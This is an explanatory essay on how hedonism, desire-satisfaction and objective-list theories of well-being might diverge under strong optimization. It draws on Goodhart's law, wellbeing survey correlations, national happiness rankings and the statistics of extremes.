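# How Theories of Well-Being Diverge Under Extreme Optimization

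## Three theories of well-being and the claim that they diverge

Philosophers use "well-being", or "welfare", to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The words "for the person" distinguish well-being from other kinds of goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a fine quality but does the painting itself no good. Likewise, giving to charity may be admirable, but that doesn't settle whether it makes the giver better off.

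Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted accounts of well-being into three families: hedonism, desire-satisfaction theories and objective-list theories. The choice among them hardly matters in daily life, because someone who recovers from an illness or makes a close friend will normally be better off on all three. But several writers have argued that the theories agree only about lives roughly like those people have lived so far, and would diverge if something powerful enough set out to make lives as good as possible by one theory's standard.

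### The three theories

Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain. Hedonists use both words broadly. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*, pain includes nausea, depression and itching, and pleasure includes both soaking in a hot tub and finishing a crossword. The simplest argument for hedonism is that pleasure seems good to nearly everyone who feels it, and it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. If a woman who used to enjoy concerts now sits through them out of habit and feels nothing, hedonism implies that they no longer benefit her, however good the playing is.

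On a desire-satisfaction theory, well-being consists in getting what one wants. A desire counts as satisfied when the wanted thing really happens, whether or not the person feels anything or even finds out. The main argument here is that what is good for people ought to connect with what they care about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate it with Stoicus, a character invented by the philosopher Fred Feldman, who wants peace and quiet rather than sensory pleasure, gets exactly that, and dies a happy man. His life seems to have gone well, and a desire theorist can easily explain why. (A hedonist with a generous idea of pleasure will answer that Stoicus did enjoy the quiet. A good deal turns on what pleasure is.)

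The simple version of desire theory has trouble with ill-informed desires. Someone may want a slice of cherry pie without knowing that she is allergic to cherries. Many desire theorists therefore count idealized desires, the ones a person would have with full information and clear reasoning.

Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Pleasure is usually on the list too. They argue that people want to write a great novel because they think it is worth writing, and that it would be odd if it were worth writing because they wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this thought to Aristotle. It also describes John Rawls's well-known case of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass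 on the university's lawns. If she really is well informed and not neurotic, a desire theorist has to accept that this is the best life for her. An objective-list theorist can say that she is missing most of what makes a life good. Critics call that elitist, and some philosophers have moved to a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit people only when they also want or enjoy them.

These are families of views without sharp boundaries. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* set the standard division, but *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for replacing it with a more expansive one. A theory of well-being covers both which things are good for people and what makes them good. A hedonist and a desire theorist could agree that only pleasant experiences are good for us but disagree about why, one citing the pleasantness and the other the fact that we want them. As long as people wanted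 nothing else, the two would never disagree about how well a life goes. And if pleasure just is an experience that the person wants to continue, as some philosophers think, the two theories become hard to tell apart. So any divergence must come from disagreement about which things are good.

### Goods, means and measurements

An intrinsic good is good for someone in itself, while an instrumental good is good for what it leads to. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth as its example of an instrumental good. Pummer's *Lopsided Lives* (2017) uses mint chocolate chip ice cream, which is good for him only insofar as it leads to things like pleasure.

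The same thing can be an intrinsic good in one theory and only a means in another. Friendship is an intrinsic good on most objective lists, while to a hedonist it is a very reliable means to pleasure. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will come to agree about what is good, observes that hedonists and desire theorists both think physical health is good for a person, even though neither regards it as intrinsically good. Much of the everyday consensus about well-being is likewise about means.

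Survey scores are evidence of how people are doing rather than theories of well-being. Researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, which measures life evaluation, or ask how much pleasant emotion they felt the day before, which measures positive affect. If a country's average rises only because researchers reworded the question, nobody there is better off. Social scientists often go further and treat life satisfaction as what well-being consists in, which is a theory. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that this theory, once spelled out, is indistinguishable from a global desire theory, in which well-being depends on people's desires about their lives as a whole. If that is right, the life satisfaction view falls within the three families already described, and the 0-to-10 answer is one imperfect way to measure life satisfaction.

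This matters to anyone choosing a welfare target, the quantity an optimizer is told to raise on people's behalf. Possible targets include income, the average survey answer and pleasure itself, and they can go wrong in different ways.

### Optimizers and Goodhart's law

An optimizer is any process that searches possible outcomes for the ones that score highest on some target. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes the basic structure as a set of options, a function that scores each one, and a choice of one that scores highly. This structure doesn't require a mind, artificial or otherwise. A firm that tries ten versions of a web page and keeps the one with the most clicks is optimizing.

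Optimization pressure is how hard the process searches. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes this exact by keeping only the options in the top fraction $\alpha$ on the measure and letting $\alpha$ shrink towards zero. Out of ten thousand lives, keeping the top tenth leaves a thousand, and keeping the top ten-thousandth leaves one. With lives, pressure also rises when the optimizer gets better at creating new options. A health minister chooses among policies that affect people much as they are, whereas a technology that could redesign moods or motives would have a far larger space to search.

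The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, a pattern now known as Goodhart's law. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a school's test scores track how much its pupils learn, and the head starts paying teachers by the scores. Lessons turn into test practice, scores go up, and learning stays the same or declines. The scores were always an imperfect proxy, or measurable stand-in, for learning, but the mismatch did no harm until the head paid teachers for high scores.

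*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports that AI research on this problem agrees on two points: the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimization pressure, and it comes from the proxy, not the optimizer's intent. Demski and Garrabrant, following earlier work by David Manheim and Garrabrant, list four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The two that matter most for well-being are regressional Goodhart, where the top scorer on an imperfectly correlated proxy is less extreme on the goal, and extremal Goodhart, where optimization reaches cases in which the observed relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.

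Goodhart's law is awkward to apply to well-being because people disagree about which quantity is the goal and which are proxies, whereas everybody agrees that the school exists for learning. If hedonism is true, a process that really maximizes pleasure is maximizing the goal itself, and Goodhart's law applies only to errors in measuring pleasure. If an objective-list theory is true, pleasure is at best one good among several, and is only a proxy for the whole list. So each theorist can regard the other theorists' targets as proxies that happened to work.

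### The argument for divergence

With these pieces the central claim can go into five steps:

1. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists rank ordinary lives in much the same order.
2. They do so because pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods usually occur together in ordinary lives.
3. A strong optimizer reaches lives in which those goods do not occur together.
4. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists rank such lives differently.
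5. So the choice of a single welfare target, harmless in ordinary conditions, matters greatly under strong optimization.

A Forethought essay argues that while optimizers are weak, hedonists and desire theorists both pursue "low-hanging fruit" such as better health. Their aims diverge as society runs out of useful means to supply and has to turn to intrinsic goods themselves, and as technology becomes precise enough to target very specific kinds of well-being. The essay suggests that a life increasingly optimized for pleasure might come to resemble undifferentiated bliss with fewer and fewer meaningful preferences, which would hold little appeal for someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what you want.

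Whether the theories agree about ordinary lives, and why, are mostly empirical questions. Researchers can check whether people who feel more pleasure also get more of what they want and have more friends. The blog post *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* denies this pattern, arguing that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated even away from the extremes because the most meaningful life is one of constant struggle against adversity. That would be a serious problem for the argument, because the theories would already diverge without an optimizer. But I would not put much weight on an imagined life of struggle, and meaning is at most one item on an objective list. Part of the agreement may not be empirical, though. If pleasure is by definition an experience the person wants to continue, then some of the overlap between pleasure and satisfied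 desire is a matter of definition, and no amount of optimization could undo it.

The claim that a strong optimizer would produce lopsided lives, Pummer's term for lives that score very high on some goods and very low on others, is also empirical. Philosophers can stipulate such lives, but the argument requires that an optimizer be able to produce them and that they score higher on its target than balanced lives do. Because nobody has lived such lives, the evidence has to be indirect, drawn from the statistics of correlated quantities and from what is technically possible.

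How each theorist would rank those lives is a philosophical question that observation will not settle. It has an answer only if each theory yields a definite ranking in such cases. An objective-list theorist who has never said how much friendship makes up for how much pain may have no ranking to give. Pummer argues that such trade-offs are hard to specify. It seems plausible that a life with no pleasure and enough pain cannot rise above some level of well-being, however much knowledge and friendship it contains. But a theorist who accepts this ceiling and also holds that less painful lives can improve without limit must accept that a tiny increase in pain can make an arbitrarily large difference to how well a life goes.

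The conclusion also assumes that somebody will optimize hard for a single target. Some proposals would give AI systems a welfare aim. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI that actively supports human flourishing. But it also warns against treating well-being "as a single objective to maximize", because people should direct their own lives. That warning would stand even if the three theories never diverged.

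### Three things "diverge" can mean

Whether the choice of target "matters greatly" depends on how far the theories diverge, and writers on the subject use "diverge" for gaps of quite different sizes.

In the mildest case, two theories could have different best outcomes, but supporters of each theory would rate both outcomes highly. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) begins with a similar example. Grip strength and arm strength correlate strongly, and the person with the strongest arm does not have the strongest grip, but his grip is still very strong. Another possibility is indifference, where raising one good past a certain point does nothing for the other. The worst is conflict, where raising one good lowers the other.

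An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a good ordinary life scores 60 out of 100 on both pleasure and desire satisfaction, the best attainable score on either is 95, and an optimizer raises pleasure to 95. In a near miss, desire satisfaction rises to 88, which a desire theorist would count as 7 points below the best attainable score. Under indifference, it stays at 60, 35 points below the best. Under conflict, it falls to 10, and she would prefer that no optimization had taken place.

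The mathematical work on Goodhart's law has a similar division. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak Goodhart when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong Goodhart when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes these cases by considering only the options that score above a threshold on the measure. In the weak case, the correlation between measure and goal among those options falls to zero as the threshold rises. In the strong case, the correlation becomes negative and the expected value of the goal falls. In a third, benign case, optimizing the measure stays useful. Which case occurs depends on how common extreme values are in the error between measure and goal. The parallel with well-being is loose, since pleasure is not desire satisfaction plus an error term.

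Alexander's essay starts with strength measures, where the best case by one measure is a near miss by another, and ends with values that conflict, a difference he notices himself. Converting the mass of the universe into nervous tissue experiencing euphoria might be ideal to one kind of utilitarian, but from a religious point of view it is "completely abominable" and nowhere near second best. He eventually replaces the strength example with a map of the Bay Area's trains, where several lines share a track for a while and then run to opposite ends of the region. This matters for the five-step argument because an imperfect correlation is enough to produce near misses but does not by itself produce conflict. Conflict needs a further reason why the goods should work against each other, and one candidate is that the hedonist's bliss crowds out preferences.

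A near miss may still be a large loss. Forethought argues that if only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, even small remaining disagreements could mean that one side's ideal future loses most of what the other side cares about. In that case, the 7 points in the example could be most of what was at stake.

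## Why the theories agree about ordinary lives, and where measurements already differ

Data on individuals mostly support the first two premises of the five-step argument, that the three theories rank ordinary lives alike and that they do so because the goods usually occur together. Data on nations are harder to interpret, because some countries that do very well on one measure are unremarkable on another.

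### Why rival theorists vote for the same policies

A town council might have to decide whether to pay for a minibus that takes isolated old people to a social club. A hedonist councillor would vote for it because loneliness is painful, a desire theorist because the old people want company, and an objective-list theorist because friendship is good for them. The three could vote together for years without finding out that they disagree about what well-being is.

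Forethought's point about physical health applies to wealth and autonomy too, since all three are useful for almost any ultimate aim. A healthy person enjoys more, gets more of what she wants, and can more easily learn and keep up friendships.

This agreement depends on technology, because it holds only while the cheapest way to supply one good also supplies the others. Suppose someone invents a harmless tablet that takes away the pain of loneliness and costs a tenth as much as the minibus. The hedonist now has a reason to switch her vote, unless the club also gives people pleasure that the tablet doesn't. The desire theorist does not, since the old people still want company and still aren't getting it, so the councillors may now vote differently even though neither has changed her mind about what is good for people. A technique that removed the wish for company would leave no unsatisfied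 desire behind, and desire theorists disagree about whether that would benefit anyone.

Health is a common cause of pleasure and satisfied desire, and a correlation that comes from a common cause disappears when someone changes one of the two quantities directly. Ice cream sales and drownings both rise in hot weather, but a shop that doubles its sales with a discount does not cause more drownings. Pleasure and satisfied desire are also directly linked, because getting what one wants is usually pleasant. So an optimizer that gave people what they wanted would probably produce a good deal of pleasure too, whereas one that produced pleasure by acting on the brain would not need to give people anything else they wanted.

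Forethought also gives reasons to discount present agreement that have little to do with technology. People who voice unusual moral views face social penalties, so they have an incentive to say what everybody else says. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who start from the same spot will be close together after ten metres whichever way they go, even if they would be far apart after a hundred miles. Similarly, if a hedonist and a desire theorist have only compared ordinary lives, their agreement tells us little about whether they would still agree after much more reflection.

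### Five types of well-being in the same people

In *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*, Margolis, Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2021) gave the same people a questionnaire for each of several theories to see how closely the goods correlate. They divided the three families of theories more finely than philosophers usually do. They split desire theories into life satisfaction and the fulfilment of particular desires, and objective lists into eudaimonia (the Greek term for flourishing, which covers goods such as friendship and creativity) and a separate list of worldly goods.

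They had to develop their own measure of desire fulfilment. They asked 252 online participants to name the six most important things they wanted in life and to rate from 1 to 7 how far they were fulfilling each one. The score was the average of the six ratings. Two weeks later, 188 of the participants repeated the exercise, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78, which is decent for a questionnaire of this kind.

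The team then recruited three more samples, of 504, 303 and 406 people, mostly British and American. To measure pleasure, they asked people how much they typically feel each of twelve emotions, such as "pleased" or "worried/anxious". They measured life satisfaction with six statements, such as "I like how my life is going", and eudaimonia with five, including one about having realized one's creative, artistic, intellectual or athletic potential. For worldly goods, they used the 16-item Rich and Sexy Well-Being Scale, which covers wealth, sex, beauty and status.

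| | Pleasure | Life satisfaction | Desire fulfilment | Eudaimonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.79 | | | |
| Desire fulfilment | 0.71 | 0.77 | | |
| Eudaimonia | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | |
| Rich and Sexy | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that two questionnaires put people in the same order with the same relative spacing, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Margolis and colleagues corrected these figures upwards for random noise in each questionnaire, so careless answers alone don't explain the gap between 0.71 and 1.

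It helps to turn the correlations into comparisons between people. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two people picked at random come in the same order on both measures is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

where $r$ is the correlation. For pleasure and desire fulfilment this gives about 75 percent, so a hedonist and a desire theorist would disagree about which of two people is better off one time in four. That is a lot of disagreement for theories that supposedly agree about ordinary lives, but nearly all of it concerns people whose lives are about equally good. Take someone in roughly the top 2 percent for pleasure and someone in the bottom 2 percent. On the same assumption, the desire theorist will agree with the hedonist about that pair more than 99 percent of the time. So premise 1 is true of large differences between ordinary lives and only roughly true of small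 ones.

The researchers also found statistical support for a single dimension underlying all five measures, which accounts for about 72 percent of the variation in the corrected correlations. They still think each type of well-being is partly distinct, because the five relate differently to other traits. Open-mindedness, which includes curiosity and imagination, correlates at 0.45 with eudaimonia but only at 0.12 with pleasure and 0.07 with desire fulfilment. If the relationship is causal, a school programme that made children more curious could look valuable to an objective-list theorist and nearly pointless to a hedonist. Narcissism correlates positively with Rich and Sexy well-being (0.23), but its correlation with the other four types is zero or slightly negative.

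All these numbers come from people rating themselves, which probably inflates them. People who are cheerful by temperament, or who like to make a good impression, will give higher answers on every questionnaire, so even unrelated things will correlate. The study included a scale for socially desirable responding, which captures part of this effect and correlates at 0.49 with pleasure, 0.48 with eudaimonia and 0.37 with desire fulfilment. Holding it constant statistically lowers the correlation between pleasure and eudaimonia from 0.62 to about 0.50, and between pleasure and desire fulfilment from 0.71 to about 0.65. This may correct too much, since the scale includes statements such as "I am very confident of my judgments" and a person whose life is going well may have good grounds for confidence. It may also correct too little, because general optimism can raise ratings too and is different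 from wanting to look good.

A bigger difficulty is that two of the three theories are about facts, while the questionnaires record beliefs. A man who wants his wife to love him will report that this desire is fulfilled if he thinks she does, even if he is wrong. People can also misjudge whether they have developed their talents. Participants often listed happiness among their most important desires, so part of the desire score is a rating of how happy they are. The true correlations between pleasure, satisfied desires and objective goods may therefore be well below those in the table. Margolis and colleagues suggest asking people about their feelings at random moments and having acquaintances rate their achievements, though they admit that such measures will often be unavailable or too expensive.

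Clark's *SWB as a Measure of Individual Well-Being* (2015) also found that life satisfaction, emotion and eudaimonia correlate quite strongly with one another in three European surveys. *Optimizing Well-Being*, by Keyes, Shmotkin and Ryff, analysed a national sample of 3,032 Americans aged 25 to 74 and concluded that satisfaction and emotion are related to, but distinct from, engagement with life's challenges. These findings do not support the claim, in the blog post mentioned earlier, that positive emotion and meaning are negatively correlated even in ordinary lives.

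The negative relationships that researchers have found mostly involve what people pursue or do rather than how well off they are. Schueller and Seligman (2010) found that people with more education and higher-status occupations were more likely to seek well-being through engagement and meaning, and less likely to seek it through pleasure. Veronika Huta and Alan Waterman's review, *Eudaimonia and Its Distinction from Hedonia* (2014), reported correlations between pleasure and flourishing from about 0 to 0.6 for people's typical levels, and from −0.3 to 0.8 for particular moments and activities. Much of that spread came from researchers defining the terms differently. Part of it is plausibly real, since revising for an exam is meaningful and not much fun, but pleasure and meaning can still go together over a whole life.

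### Nations that rank differently on different measures

The polling company Gallup surveys about 1,000 people a year in most countries. To measure life evaluation, its interviewers ask people to picture a ladder numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which rung they stand on. They also ask whether people experienced various feelings during a lot of the previous day.

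*International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the latest World Happiness Report, ranks 147 countries by their average ladder score for 2023 to 2025. Finland is top with 7.764, followed by Iceland (7.540), Denmark (7.539) and Costa Rica (7.439). Afghanistan is last with 1.446. Its ranking for positive emotions is quite different, with six of the top ten countries in Latin America, two in Southeast Asia and only one in Western Europe.

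Gallup publishes its own Positive Experience Index, the percentage of yes answers to questions about rest, respect, laughter, learning and enjoyment. Newsroom Panama's *Gallup Survey* gives scores from the 2023 surveys, which can be set beside the ladder scores:

| Country | Life evaluation, 2023–2025 (0–10) | Rank of 147 | Positive Experience Index, 2023 (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 6.972 | 12 | 84 |
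| United States | 6.816 | 23 | 73 |
| Panama | 6.547 | 39 | 86 |
| Guatemala | 6.533 | 42 | 85 |
| Paraguay | 6.198 | 57 | 86 |

The world average on the index was 71. Paraguay, which tied with Panama for the highest score, ranks 57th on life evaluation. The United States ranks 23rd on life evaluation and is close to average on positive experience. The pattern had already appeared in 2019, when the World Economic Forum's *These are the world's most positive countries* reported a Gallup executive's contrast between Latin Americans' emotions and the Nordic countries' life ratings.

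But life evaluation and positive emotion also agree about some countries. Mexico does well on both. Denmark ranks first for enjoyment in Gallup's country table, with 93 percent to Paraguay's 92. Afghanistan has the lowest life evaluation and the least frequent positive emotions. Scott Alexander's essay contrasts a Finn with a highly rated life and a Costa Rican with more positive emotion, but the example now works badly as a contrast between the two countries, because Costa Rica has risen to fourth place on life evaluation. As with individuals, the measures agree about very large differences and disagree about moderate ones.

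Helliwell and colleagues have also estimated how six national characteristics relate to each measure. Their estimates allow a rough test of the shared-instruments argument, because the six include income per head, healthy life expectancy and freedom to make life choices, which roughly match Forethought's wealth, health and autonomy. Of these three, only freedom predicts both measures. Income and health clearly predict life evaluation but have no significant relationship with positive emotions. On their estimates, a country with twice the income per head of an otherwise similar country will have a ladder score about 0.2 points higher and no more laughter or enjoyment. The researchers advise caution about cause and effect, since happier people may also become healthier and more trusting. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that wealth serves pleasure and desire equally well.

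The two kinds of measure have also moved differently over time. Between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, life evaluation rose significantly in 79 countries and fell significantly in 41. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2026* (2026) reports that, over roughly the same years, the share of people who reported physical pain on the previous day rose by 10 percentage points, and the shares who reported worry and sadness rose by 8 points each. A hedonist could reasonably think that the world got worse during this period, even though life evaluation rose in more countries than it fell.

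Ranking countries by meaning in life gives yet another order. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener used Gallup data to compare 132 nations in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations* (2014). People in wealthy countries were much more satisfied with their lives, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. People in poor countries were also more religious, which accounted for part of the difference in meaning.

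*The Global Flourishing Study* (2025), by Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues, covers more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and territories. Its flourishing score combines happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. Indonesia scored highest and Japan lowest. On the life-evaluation ladder, however, Japan is 61st with 6.130 and Indonesia 87th with 5.617. An objective-list theorist who puts meaning and relationships on the list could rank these two countries differently from someone who relies on the ladder, though both would be using respectable surveys.

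### Income and the $75,000 plateau

In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 survey responses from Americans and found what looked like a clear divergence among individuals. Life evaluation kept rising with income as far as the data went. Emotional well-being, which they measured with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, levelled off at about $75,000 a year. If that were right, a raise would make a well-paid person better off by her own overall judgment but not by a hedonist's standard.

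Matthew Killingsworth got a different answer in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He used a phone app to ask some 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at that moment, rather than the day before, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Average feeling rose by about the same amount with each doubling of income, with no sign of a plateau.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked on the conflict together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). Reanalysing Killingsworth's data, they found a plateau only among the least happy people, roughly a fifth of the sample, whose feelings improved with income only up to about $100,000. For happier people the rise continued, and in the happiest group it got steeper. Kahneman and Deaton's 2010 study had missed this because of a ceiling effect. Most people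 say yes when asked whether they felt enjoyment yesterday, and a yes-or-no question cannot separate a pleasant day from a wonderful one, so the study had in effect measured unhappiness.

The joint paper removed most of the apparent gap between life evaluation and feeling in high earners. It did not show that money caused the better feelings, or that the two measures track each other closely. The paper also bears on the national data, because the World Happiness Report and Gallup's index both measure positive emotion with yes-or-no questions about yesterday. Positive answers exceed 90 percent in the leading countries, so these questions may understate differences among places where life is fairly pleasant. This ceiling could explain some of the missing relationship between national income and positive emotion.

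### Culture, translation and what a national average can show

People in different countries may also use the same scales differently. Alan Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues reported in 2009 that French respondents choose the ends of a scale less often than Americans do, which makes Americans look happier. In 2018 the economists Jorge Alvarez and Fernanda Marquez-Padilla tested whether school marks affect the answers. Someone who grew up with a pass mark of 75 percent might call a mediocre life an 8, while someone who grew up where the pass mark was much lower might call a good life a 5. They found that a country's pass mark predicted how people there answered questions with numerical scales, but not questions answered in words, such as "have you ever felt on top of the world".

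Response style is less convincing as a complete explanation. If reporting habits explained most of the differences between countries, immigrants would keep giving scores typical of their home countries. Helliwell and colleagues recall that an earlier World Happiness Report ranked countries separately by the answers of native-born and foreign-born residents and got essentially the same order. In the 20 happiest countries, the native-born averaged only about 0.2 points more. Immigrants' origins had some effect, and people tend to move to happier countries, but the similarity suggests that ladder scores mostly reflect circumstances.

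Yes-or-no questions have their own bias, because some people tend to say yes to whatever the interviewer asks. A population with this habit should report many positive and many negative feelings. Armenia might be an example. At 98 percent, it has the highest share of people who say others treated them with respect all day, and it is also in the top ten for negative emotions. Afghanistan does not fit this pattern, because it reports the fewest positive emotions and has one of the highest rates of negative ones.

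The ladder is easier to translate than questions about particular feelings because it doesn't need a word for "happy". "Enjoyment" needs an equivalent in every language, and a slightly stronger or weaker word will change how many people say yes. Culture may also affect well-being itself. Latin American countries have ladder scores about 0.5 points higher than their income and other characteristics predict, and researchers have attributed this partly to family and social life. If so, correcting for culture would remove a real benefit. East Asian countries score slightly below prediction, and Helliwell and colleagues suggest that people there may think about and report the quality of their lives differently.

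Helliwell and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the same people supply both the life evaluations and some of the factors used to explain them, such as freedom and social support. They split each country's respondents at random and used one half's answers about these factors to predict the other half's life evaluations. The estimates changed by less than 6 percent, so individual moods are not driving the national results. The test cannot detect a habit of answering that a whole country shares, because both halves have it.

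We can learn little from a national average, even a perfect one, about whether pleasure, satisfied desire and objective goods go together in one person's life. William Robinson showed why in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Immigrants were less literate than other residents of the United States, but states with more immigrants had higher literacy because immigrants had settled in places where literacy was already high. Similarly, poor countries can have higher average meaning and lower average satisfaction than rich ones even if, within every country, the people who find their lives most meaningful are also the most satisfied. Paraguay's 86 and 6.198 are averages over different questions, and they don't show that any Paraguayan is both cheerful and dissatisfied with her life.

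National averages are better evidence about what happens when a government picks a target. On the World Happiness Report's estimates, a government that wanted a higher ladder score would have reason to pursue growth and health as well as freedom. When the share of people satisfied with their freedom to choose what to do with their lives is 10 percentage points higher, a country's ladder score is about 0.15 points higher and its rate of positive emotions about 4 percentage points higher. A government that wanted more positive emotion would therefore have the same reason to protect freedom but, on these figures, very little reason to care about growth. The two governments would spend differently, but neither would do anything the other considered harmful.

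## Why the best life on one measure is rarely the best on another

Finland ranks first for life evaluation, while Panama and Paraguay rank first for positive experience. Two measures can be closely correlated across a whole population and still have different cases at the top, so these rankings are hardly evidence that something in Finnish life gets in the way of enjoyment, though that may be true.

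### Why the tails come apart

Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay took this idea from Gregory Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014), a blog post about the far ends, or tails, of correlated quantities. Lewis starts with examples from sport. A faster serve helps a tennis player win, but the players with the fastest serves on record were not the best players of their time. Height helps in basketball, yet many thousands of American men who are taller than the average NBA player are not in the NBA.

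One possible explanation is that too much of a good thing does harm. Very tall players might be less agile, and someone who practises nothing but serving will neglect her backhand. Lewis guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common. But the pattern turns up almost everywhere (the smartest parents don't have the smartest children), and it would be odd if every pair of correlated quantities had its own trade-off. He therefore offers a second, statistical explanation that requires no trade-offs, so it does not depend on whether pleasure and the other goods compete for the same resources.

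If each person is a dot on a chart, with pleasure on the horizontal axis and desire satisfaction on the vertical one, and the two are correlated, the dots usually form a tilted ellipse. The ellipse gets narrower as the correlation gets stronger, but its upper right end is always rounded. So the dot furthest to the right, the person with the most pleasure, sits a little lower than the highest dot, the person with the most desire satisfaction. In a small group, one outlier may come first on both. Lewis notes that it takes a fairly large sample to fill in the rounded sides, and a larger one when the correlation is tight.

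To explain the rounding, he pretends that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, in equal parts, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence. (Standard deviations measure spread. About 2 percent of people are more than 2 above average, and about 3 in 100,000 are more than 4 above.) Probably none of the ten is also 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. But there will be around 500 people at +3 in intelligence, and about eleven of them will be that conscientious. Each of the eleven will be richer than a typical member of the smarter group. The smarter group is still richer on average, but it is too small to be likely to include the richest person.

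The same reasoning applies to lives. Good health probably contributes to both pleasure and satisfied desires, but a cheerful temperament adds more to pleasure, and modest ambitions make it easier to get everything one wants. The person with the most pleasure in a large population is likely to have good health and an exceptionally cheerful temperament. Those traits don't make her likely to have exceptionally modest ambitions too, and someone slightly less cheerful who has such ambitions will score higher on desire satisfaction.

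For bell-curve quantities there is an exact formula for the gap. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, call them $X$ and $Y$, and let $r$ be their correlation. Then

$$Y = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z,$$

where $Z$ stands for everything that affects $Y$ independently of $X$. Because $Z$ averages zero even among people with extreme values of $X$, a person who scores $x$ on the first measure will on average score $rx$ on the second.

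Lewis makes a small mistake in this step by multiplying by $r^2$ instead of $r$. He writes that when $r^2$ is 0.5, someone 4 standard deviations above average on one quantity should be only 2 above on the other. But if $r^2$ is 0.5, then $r$ is about 0.71 and the expected score is about 2.8. The mistake exaggerates how much the two quantities diverge at the extremes, but his main argument still holds.

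### The most pleasant of a million lives

Suppose an optimizer chooses the most pleasurable of a million lives. If pleasure scores follow a bell curve, the highest is on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, by the methods in Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Multiplying that by $r$, the correlation between pleasure and desire satisfaction, gives the life's expected desire-satisfaction score. The middle row of the table uses Margolis and colleagues' figure for $r$, 0.71. The last column is a rough calculation.

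| Correlation | Expected desire-satisfaction score of the most pleasant life | Lives in the million that beat this score | Chance that one life tops both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.4 | about 6 | about 1 in 5 |
| 0.71 | 3.5 | about 280 | about 1 in 30 |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | about 1,800 | about 1 in 100 |

Even with a correlation of 0.6, the most pleasant life can be expected to score about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean for desire satisfaction, which is in the top 0.2 percent of lives. That is an average, and about one time in ten the score will be below 1.9. But the chance that the most pleasant life is worse than average for desire satisfaction is less than 1 in 5,000.

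A desire theorist would still prefer the result of a longer search. The highest of ten billion scores is about 6.45, so at a correlation of 0.6 the expected desire-satisfaction score rises from 2.9 to 3.9, even though the gap between the two scores widens from 1.9 to 2.6.

The chance that a single life comes first on both lists does shrink. At a correlation of 0.9 it is about 1 in 5 for a million lives and about 1 in 10 for ten billion, and for any correlation below 1 it eventually falls towards zero. The underlying result goes back to a 1960 paper by Sibuya, according to *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (2014). The textbook-style treatment in *Multivariate extreme value theory* (2024) amounts to this, for normally distributed scores:

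$$\lim_{z \to \infty} P(Y > z \mid X > z) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } r < 1.$$

As the bar $z$ rises, a life that clears it for pleasure becomes less and less likely to clear the same bar for desire satisfaction. Statisticians call this asymptotic independence. The name is slightly misleading, because a life at the top for pleasure is still far above average for desire satisfaction. With a million lives and a correlation of 0.6, the chance that the same life ranks first on both measures is some ten thousand times higher than it would be if the measures were unrelated. Gwern writes that this chance approaches $1/n$ for $n$ cases, the figure for unrelated measures, which is too pessimistic.

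Different winners are therefore very weak evidence about how well two measures agree. In Gwern's simulations with 147 cases, the number of countries the World Happiness Report ranks, the correlation has to be about 0.92 before the same case has an even chance of topping both lists. Finland, which tops that ranking, could easily miss first place for positive emotion even if the two measures agreed much better than they do.

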